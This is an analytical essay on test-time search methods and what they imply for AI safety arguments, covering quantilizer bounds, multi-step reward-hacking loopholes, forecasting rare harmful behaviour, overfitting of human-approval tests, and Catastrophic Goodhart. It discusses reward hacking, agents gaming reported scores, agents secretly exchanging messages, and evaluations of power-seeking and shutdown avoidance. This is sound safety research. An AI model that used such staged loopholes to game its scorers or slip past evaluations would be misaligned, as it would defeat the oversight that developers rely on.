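A model that keeps returning to the same answer as it revises is like a hill-climbing algorithm at a local optimum. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, call a set of answers an attractor if the model is unlikely to leave it once there. They tested three ways of building on earlier answers, with three models and three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four rounds.

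Settling on an answer is harmless if the answer is right. But in 15.4% of the pairs where both runs ended in attractors, only one attractor contained a correct answer. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping the bad attractors could add at least 5.8 percentage points to accuracy.

Their remedy is to pick a model at random for each new response. GPT OSS 120B was the strongest of the three models, and Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B were much weaker. When run alone on one olympiad problem, GPT OSS kept answering 17424. When it also received Gemma's answer of 132, which was even further from the correct value, it had to reconcile the two arguments and found its own mistake. It then answered 263, and in the next round it gave the correct answer, 69169.

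The table gives average coverage over the three sets of problems, calculated from their figures. Each method had 60 attempts per problem, and the last column averages the three sequential methods.

| Models used | Independent attempts | Attempts that build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B alone | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Random choice of three models | 74.0% | 77.3% |

Rance and colleagues report the 3.3-point advantage over independent attempts with the same mixture of models. The advantage over independent attempts by GPT OSS alone, the better parallel method, is 1.9 points. Even so, mixing helped the sequential methods and slightly harmed independent sampling, so the weaker models apparently contributed by changing the search rather than by solving problems themselves.

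Coverage counts a problem as solved even if the model later abandons the correct answer, and mixing made models do this more often. Rance and colleagues therefore shifted gradually towards using only GPT OSS. With this schedule, one of the three methods gained 2.2 points in final accuracy on olympiad problems and 2.3 on games. They tested no frontier models. Runs got stuck much less often on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

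Another approach saves useful parts of many attempts instead of revising whole answers. In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) draw 32 independent attempts and have the model list the intermediate conclusions it considers sound and the dead ends it reached. They remove near-duplicates and add the list to the prompt for the next 32 attempts. They run three such rounds after the first, for a total of 128 attempts.

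Their theory explains the potential gain with a version of the ten-step example in which the steps are independent. If each attempt gets each step right half the time, ten independent attempts have a 1% chance of including one that gets all ten steps right. If every correct step can be saved, the same ten attempts have a 99% chance of supplying all ten steps between them. This assumes that the model saves no harmful mistakes.

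The table gives accuracy for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and the last row uses 100 mathematics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard problems.

| Test | Single answer | Repeated self-revision | Majority of 128 | Recycled conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2024 | 57.4% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.0% | 72.6% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
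| IMO-AnswerBench | 50.5% | 50.1% | 56.3% | 60.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.0% | 26.2% | 33.4% | 44.8% |

The recycling figures are the average accuracy of single answers in the last round, without a vote. Across three models and these four tests, recycling beat the majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning on IMO-AnswerBench, where recycling scored 42.3% and the majority vote scored 46.0%. Part of the improvement came from fewer answers hitting the length limit, but recycling also helped on hard problems when Wang and colleagues counted only finished answers.

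Much of the gain in mathematics didn't require careful extraction. PaCoRe, which just pastes earlier final answers into the prompt, reached 73.1% on HMMT 2024 and 80.2% on HMMT 2025. But on TravelPlanner, which requires planning a trip under many constraints, PaCoRe never succeeded, while recycling succeeded 34.4% of the time and self-revision 28.1%.

### How good the checks have to be

The ten-step example assumed a perfect check after each step. Suppose instead that the check passes every correct step but also passes a wrong one with probability f. The user checks the final answer perfectly and starts again if it is wrong. A step that passes is then correct with probability 1/(1+f), and the expected total number of guesses is 20·(1+f)⁹.

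| Wrong steps that pass | Expected guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 10% | 47 |
| 50% | 769 |
| All | 10,240 |

A slightly unreliable check keeps most of the advantage, but one that misses half the errors loses most of it. Errors also compound, so longer tasks need better checks. Consistent with this, a 2024 comparison by Ziru Chen and colleagues, cited by Zeng and colleagues, found that self-revision beat best-of-n once the feedback was more than 90% accurate.

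This condition explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In the graph task, the model can check every move against the list of lines, and reaching a target proves that the route is right. A model revising its own mathematics has only its own judgement, which often caused the error. Recycling also relies on the model's judgement, but it draws on 32 separate attempts, so it probably depends less on any one mistake.

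Gu and colleagues directly tested the effect of better feedback. In their main programming experiments, models received errors from only a few public tests, so revision stopped when a program passed those tests, even if it was still wrong. When models also received errors from the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct, successive answers did as well as independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-weight R1 model. The 7-billion-weight model still did worse with successive answers, so accurate feedback helps only if the model can use it.

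## What this means for AI safety arguments

Several arguments about AI safety assume that a system draws its outputs from a fixed distribution and keeps the best. The counting argument for scheming makes this assumption about training. Some reassuring arguments use it to conclude that weak selection is safe, that a system won't find rare loopholes, or that human approval remains a fair test. A more alarming argument uses it to conclude that strong optimisation ruins any imperfect score. Adaptive search weakens the reassuring arguments in some cases and the alarming one in others.

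### Limited selection as a safeguard

If a model rarely produces harmful outputs, picking the best of a few outputs cannot make harm common. The winner in best-of-n is one of the n draws, so it can be harmful only if at least one draw is harmful. If each draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of that is at most n·p. If one answer in a billion is harmful, the best of 1,000 is harmful at most one time in a million, even if the score ranks every harmful answer first. Similarly, the winner can't do more harm than all n draws together, so its average harm is at most n times that of a single draw.

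Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top share q of a base distribution, have a matching bound. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula in which each action above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, and each action below it gets zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the chance of harm is at most p/q, where p is the chance of harm under the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

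Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better trade-off between score and guaranteed safety. The post *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a rule makes some action t times as likely, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the expected harm would then be t times its base level. To get the highest score for a given t, a designer starts with the best-scoring action and works down, multiplying each probability by t until the new probabilities add up to 1, which gives a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

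These guarantees multiply the base rate of harmful answers, so developers need to estimate that rate first. If they test 10,000 answers and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Picking the best of 100 answers can multiply the rate by up to 100, so this test guarantees only that at most 3% of chosen answers are harmful. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need to test about 300 million answers and find no harm.

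*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but also asks where a trusted heap would come from. Records of what people do might provide one for tasks that people already perform. A language model trained with reinforcement learning is a less obvious choice, because training may already have made some harmful outputs common.

The quantilizer guarantee also covers only hidden harms. Suppose a score measures how quickly a nurse works. Washing hands takes time, so the top 10% of actions by speed may leave it out, and a quantilizer would then lose a hidden benefit that the base distribution provided. *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

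Limiting optimisation also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of a system's planning, not just the harmful part. The smooth slope in 1,000 dimensions shows how severe the restriction can be. Picking from the top 1% gives an average score of about 0.08, while blind hill climbing reaches 0.5 in some 700 tries. Random draws reach 0.5 about once in 10⁶⁴ tries, so any method that usually reaches it must make some outcomes at least 10⁶⁴ times as likely as random drawing does. These outcomes may well be harmless, but a bound based on the base rate can no longer guarantee that.

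### When outputs change the source

The bound for best-of-n assumes that all draws come from the original distribution. Suppose developers instead train a model to reproduce the winners of best-of-100, draw from the new model, and repeat. If scores never tie, the winner's rank is below t with probability t¹⁰⁰ after one round and t¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ after two. Two rounds therefore match the best of 10,000 draws from the original model, and five rounds match the best of ten billion. The table tracks a harmful answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion and has the highest score.

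| Rounds of best-of-100 | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 9.5% |
| 5 | over 99.99% |

Each round stays within the bound, because it makes the answer at most 100 times as likely as it was in the round before. But a single round of best-of-500 would have left the chance at one in two million.

Real training doesn't reproduce the winners' distribution exactly. If the first round supplied 10,000 winners as training examples, it would require a million draws, and there is only a 0.1% chance that the harmful answer would be among them. If it wasn't drawn, the model could learn it only through training on other answers that happened to make it more likely.

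Choosing one step at a time has a similar effect. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks each of ten steps from the top tenth of its options, a particular ten-step plan can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. A harmful plan with a base probability of 10⁻¹² could then occur 1% of the time. Picking from the top tenth of complete plans instead would limit the factor to 10, but the system would lose most of the advantage of selecting good steps separately.

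### Loopholes too rare to find

Another reassuring argument concerns flaws in how developers score a task. If a system makes a million attempts and each has a 10⁻¹² chance of finding a loophole, the chance that any of them does is one in a million. This is correct for independent attempts from a fixed distribution, however well the loophole scores.

An adaptive search may need far fewer attempts than independent sampling. Suppose the loophole consists of four stages, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt, and the score rises after each stage. A search that keeps every improvement needs 1,000 attempts per stage on average, or 4,000 in total. The table shows the same loophole divided into different numbers of equally likely stages.

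| Separately rewarded stages | Chance of each | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 | 600 |
| 12 | 1 in 10 | 120 |

If the score rises only when all four stages are complete, the first three don't guide the search, so all four must occur in one attempt and the average is again a trillion attempts. If the first two stages each raise the score but the last two do so only together, the average is about one million attempts, nearly all of them on the final jump. The loophole's overall probability is therefore a poor guide to whether a search will find it, and the probability of the least likely jump the search must make without an intermediate reward is a much better one.

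A partial exploit also has to score better than the honest attempts it competes with, or the search will discard it. A scorer can still be protected if the model rarely produces the exploit, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' experiments when the model almost never produced empty answers.

Removing partial credit from one task may not be enough, because a model can learn the same stages from other tasks. Suppose it learns to search through files, edit settings and write test programs for legitimate reasons, and this raises the chance of each of the four stages from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Finding the whole loophole then takes 10,000 attempts on average, although nobody rewarded any part of it as an exploit. Developers would find this hard to rule out, because the same transfer of skills makes training useful.

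One way to restore the protection is to stop later success from rewarding earlier steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that ignores any outcome beyond a short time horizon. It cites Farquhar et al. (2025), who found that combining this training with feedback on whether each step deserves approval can avoid multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. In the four-stage example, the method removes any reward that an early stage would earn only through the final exploit. It doesn't help if an early stage gains approval immediately.

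Attempts are also hard to count, because one program or one long chain of reasoning can try many possibilities before it gives an answer. Developers can't assume that attempts are independent, either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages. If agents pass on partial successes, a million of them can work as one adaptive search.

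### Forecasting rare behaviour from samples

Users send a deployed model far more queries than its developers can test, so developers would like to predict rare failures from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular unwanted behaviour, which is informative even for queries it nearly always refuses.

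They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities. The method assumes that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest of many random draws.

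Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of settings, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were within a factor of ten and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast can be badly misleading.

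Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities. Jones and colleagues also tested their method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere. It predicted the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points.

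The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries are independent draws from one distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adjust their queries in response to the model's answers. Such an attacker can start from the most promising query and improve it, so 90,000 adaptive queries may succeed even when the forecast predicts that 90,000 independent ones would fail.

Developers could instead search for the bad behaviour with an optimiser. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find cases too rare to come up in practice, and may miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck at a local optimum. Sampling therefore seems better suited to estimating the risk from ordinary use, and adaptive search to testing resistance to attackers.

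### Human approval as a held-back test

Garrabrant wanted to keep human approval out of the search and use it only as a separate test. A design that met the written specifications without doing what they were meant to ensure would then pass only if it also happened to fool people.

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a test consists of m cases drawn at random. Even if the cases are representative, some candidates will do better on them by luck than they would on new cases. If someone chooses all k candidates before seeing any results, the largest error in their measured scores is around √(ln k / m). If each candidate can depend on earlier results, the error can be as large as √(k / m). Smith (2017) sets out both results in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*. For 10,000 cases and 1,000 candidates, the formulas give 2.6 and 32 percentage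 points, ignoring constant factors.

The difference comes from how many candidates the search could have ended with. With k fixed candidates, there are only k possibilities, any of which might score well by luck. If the test answers each query with a yes or no, k answers have 2ᵏ possible combinations, and each could lead to a different final candidate. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the first formula turns ln k into 0.69k. More detailed answers can leak more about the test set. In Smith's extreme example, the last digits of one answer reveal the whole test set, so the second candidate can score perfectly without having learned anything.

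A less contrived example uses random data, where no method can be expected to predict a yes-or-no label correctly more than half the time. An analyst tests 999 useless predictors on 10,000 cases, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Smith reports that the vote scores 55% on the same cases, and a normal approximation gives 57%. Picking the highest-scoring predictor would give only about 51.6%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that this procedure resembles the ordinary practice of combining several models.

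Researchers therefore expected heavily used tests to become unreliable, but most have held up well. ImageNet, a large collection of pictures, has been used for years to compare image classifiers, usually on a test set of 50,000 pictures. With 5,000 adaptive queries, the theory would allow an error of about 32 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested classifiers on a new set of pictures, assembled by closely following the original procedure. The classifiers did worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed. A gain of one percentage point on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new test. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test, we would expect the gain on the new one to be smaller than one point.

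Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle provide a broader check. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test throughout the competition, while a private part determines the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported frequent, significant overfitting, with entries scoring better on the reused public data than on the fresh private data. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later studied 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little overfitting, with a gap typically below one percentage point even among the best entries.

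In a speech-recognition competition, for example, contestants made 24,263 submissions to a public test of only 3,171 cases. The worst-case formula gives an error above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Yet among the top tenth of submissions, public and private accuracy differed by about 1%, and the private scores tended to be higher. Roelofs and colleagues found larger gaps in three competitions with unusual tests. One had 90 public cases, another drew all its data from seven people, and the third had public and private parts that weren't comparable.

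This good record has several plausible explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, 2019) shows that ImageNet models make unusually similar predictions. Testing many similar models gives fewer chances for luck, as with correlated draws in best-of-n. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that having many possible labels, as ImageNet does, also limits overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that making real progress in these competitions was easier than substantially exploiting the test.

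AI systems now run such searches themselves, and the evidence about them is mixed. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes research agents competing on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions. It cites earlier experiments in which the share of medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if each agent's final entry had been chosen by its test score rather than by the score that guided the search. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents gaming the scores they report. Part of the gap must also be luck, because choosing by test score favours entries that happened to do well on the test.

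By contrast, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found little overfitting when automated methods searched for good model settings over 200 steps. Scores on the data used to guide the search and on fresh data improved together, and the gaps between them were small. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning settings directly on the test set of a widely used benchmark.

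*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) connects the question to compression. If a search's final result can be described in 50 bits, it is one of at most 2⁵⁰ possibilities, however many queries the search made. For 2⁵⁰ possibilities and 10,000 cases, the same formula gives an error of about 6 points.

The benchmark record is only partly reassuring about human approval. Statistical overfitting comes from a limited number of test cases, so adding cases reduces it. But if people consistently approve rockets that look impressive but can't fly, more judgements of the same kind won't help. In the procedure that worried Garrabrant more, the search can also query an accurate model of the person millions of times before anyone sees a design, which is more like training on the test set than like researchers checking a benchmark.

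Developers can keep a test useful for longer by limiting the information they get from it. Suppose they revise a model after each failed safety test and see only whether it passed or failed. Twenty results allow about a million possible sequences of revisions. The error is then about 4 points with 10,000 test cases, but 37 points with 100. If developers need numerical scores, they can add random noise to them. Smith describes a noise-adding method whose error is about k^(1/4)/√m for k adaptive queries on m cases, or 5.6 points for 1,000 queries on 10,000 cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) provides a practical algorithm for reusing a test many times. These methods protect against chance patterns in the cases, but they don't correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

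### When errors dominate the highest scores

One argument in AI safety is that strong optimisation makes any imperfect proxy score worthless. Such a score is the true value plus an error. Most candidates have moderate errors, but an extreme score may be much more likely to come from an enormous error than from an enormous true value. If so, a sufficiently powerful optimiser will choose candidates whose scores are almost entirely error.

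In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this happens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In one of their models, the optimiser picks at random among candidates that score above a threshold, which is close to best-of-n. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

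Both theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, along with further technical conditions. If errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected candidates back to that of a random candidate. If the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit as the threshold rises.

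The benefit of picking the candidate with the highest proxy score depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. If the true value follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0, and the error is also normal with the same spread, the best of 1,000 candidates by proxy score has an average true value of 2.3, and the best of a million has 3.4. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, the best of 1,000 averages about 0.4 and the best of a million about 0.04, so drawing a thousand times as many candidates removes most of the benefit.

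Light tails offer no such protection if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have large normal errors and all others have none. At very high thresholds, nearly all the selected candidates come from that range and have a large error, so their average true value can't rise much above 1. They think some such dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues found that true value fell under strong optimisation.

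Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each reward model, and used one of the two to score 16,000 strings generated by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for one ambiguous result on random strings. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, though samples of this size give little evidence about the far tail.

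### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Heavy tails also undermine the penalty on KL divergence that developers use to keep a trained model near its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Suppose the original model's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces them with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average score by 15. Its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, because it so rarely departs from the original's behaviour.

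The quantilizer's guarantee would rule out this policy, because the policy makes some outputs ten trillion times as likely. A limit on KL divergence restricts the average change in log probability, so it allows enormous changes in the probability of very rare outputs. A limit on the largest change is safer for a system whose rare failures could be catastrophic.

Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. In practice, training won't reach outputs with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ unless partial rewards lead towards them. Kwa and colleagues also note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

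Developers can also remove the heavy tail by capping the reward. Researchers who train AI to play video games commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But the true value may be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI stock trader, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if its reward were capped.

### What the tail argument implies for adaptive search

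The tail theorems apply to any search that leaves the relative odds of candidates with equal scores unchanged, however quickly it reaches high scores. Such searches include pure adaptive search and, for a single question, ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

A limit on the error that holds for *every* candidate is stronger still. If the error can never exceed 0.1, a candidate with a score of 5 has a true value of at least 4.9, whatever search found it.

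A tail estimated from random samples doesn't provide such a limit, because local search can reach candidates that sampling would never produce. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find strings that one of their reward models scored highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, and the language model had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² of producing it. The search didn't find the enormous errors that a heavy tail would imply, but it covered only a tiny part of the space of possible strings. *Embedded Agency* warns that some failures of a proxy don't appear until optimisation becomes powerful.

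Local search can also do better than the tail argument predicts. Suppose the enormous errors belong to isolated candidates whose neighbours all have ordinary scores. A hill climber would almost never find one of these candidates, because no slope leads there. Best-of-n would pick one if it appeared among the samples.

For a search that follows gradients, the steepness of the error matters more than its tail. Suppose the true value and the error rise in directions at right angles to each other, and the error rises three times as steeply. A small step along the proxy's gradient then raises the error by nine times as much as the true value, so 90% of the gain in the proxy's score is error. This can happen even where the error is small. The importance of steepness fits Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's finding that local search did better once they had trained the proxy to match the true value's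 gradient.
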